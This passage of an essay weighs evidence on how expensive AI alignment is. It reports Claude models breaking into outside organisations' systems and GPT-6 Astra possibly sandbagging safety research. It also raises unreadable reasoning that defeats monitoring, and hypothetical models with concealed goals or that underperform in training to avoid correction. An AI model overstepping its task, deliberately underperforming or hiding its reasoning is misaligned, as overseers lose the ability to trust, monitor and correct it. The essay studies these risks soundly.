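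A real dispute of this kind arose when Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the cause was misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this claim. If misconfiguration was the whole explanation, the incidents are about as likely whether alignment is cheap or expensive to solve. If the models knew that they had gone beyond their task and continued anyway, their training had failed in a way that may be expensive to correct.

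Outside reviews of present-day risk are weak evidence for the same reason. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A current model can be low-risk because developers have aligned it or because it isn't capable enough to do great harm. In the second case, the finding has almost no bearing on the cost of aligning its successors.

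Developers often look for misbehaviour in the text a model writes while working, which is harder when the model's reasoning is hard to read. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it alarming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lacks monitorability, meaning that overseers can't easily follow what it is doing. Unreadable reasoning makes a false success more likely in every future test, though it doesn't show that a model is misaligned. It may also raise D directly, if researchers have to develop another way to see what models are thinking.

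Some evidence bears on whether AI systems can take over the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If it lacks the necessary skills, a later model may do better, and people will have to do more of the work until then. If it can do the work but holds back, Leike's plan becomes more expensive, because people would have to solve part of the alignment problem before they could trust it.

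### The value of learning how hard alignment is

Martin argues that strategies that are helpful or even necessary if alignment is easy can be dangerous if it is hard. For example, if alignment needs decades of theory, further work on training with human ratings may only make AI more capable and hide its faults. Learning how hard the problem is could therefore be worth more than progress on any one method.

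Demonstrating an alignment failure may be easier than solving alignment, because researchers don't need to know how to prevent the failure. A convincing demonstration could also help governments agree on a pause they would otherwise reject.

To see how much such knowledge might be worth, suppose a government must choose between spending $100 billion on research and negotiating a long delay. Research succeeds if D is at most $100 billion. The delay has a 60% chance of success, whatever alignment costs. Research has a 56.5% chance under the probabilities from the worked update, so the government chooses the delay.

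| What the government knows | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | 60% |
| The result of the test in the worked update | 66% |
| Whether D is above or below $100 billion | 83% |
| The result of a test that can falsely succeed, taken at face value | 54% |

The test helps because the government switches to research if the method works. A test that would never change the government's choice would not help. In the last row, the government switches after every apparent success, even though many are false, and does worse than it would have without the test.

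A commenter on *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* observed that people with the best expertise disagree wildly about how hard alignment is, and proposed funding a systematic evaluation of their reasoning. This would be inexpensive, wouldn't require new AI models, and could expose plain mistakes. But where the experts agree on the facts and differ in their expectations about untested systems, it might only describe the disagreement more precisely.

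The decisive evidence may arrive late. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all expect current methods to run into problems once models are clearly superhuman. At level 8 of Martin's difficulty scale, experiments on weaker systems don't predict what stronger ones will do, and the first failure could be irreversible. So the more research alignment requires, the less warning people may get.

Hubinger's partial answer is to build models with deliberately planted faults, known as model organisms. Researchers can then study a danger before it appears in a product, and they know what a successful fix should remove. He wants to use model organisms next to study training on long-term goals. But a planted fault may be easier to find or remove than one that develops by itself.

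### Results that would move the estimate

Some results would be much more likely in a cheap world than in an expensive one:

- Developers train models extensively on long-term tasks, such as running a business for profit, and find no hidden goals. The finding would count for more if their inspection tools had already detected goals that another team planted in secret.
- A model answers thousands of questions whose answers nobody can check for a year. When the answers become known, it proves to have been as honest about them as about questions people could check at once. This would test Martin's level 4 directly.
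- Researchers find a way to supervise hard tasks without clear right answers, and it works on several generations of models without changes.

Other results would favour high costs:

- Inspection finds a concealed long-term goal in a released model that had passed every test of its behaviour.
- A model deliberately performs badly during training so that developers can't change its goals.
- A method that worked on several generations fails abruptly on the next, and its developers can't restore the effect with more data or better ratings.

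Before anyone runs an experiment, optimists and pessimists could write down how likely they think each result is, because it is easy to decide afterwards that one had expected the result. If both sides give the same probabilities, the experiment can't settle their disagreement about cost, and the money might be better spent on an experiment where their probabilities differ.
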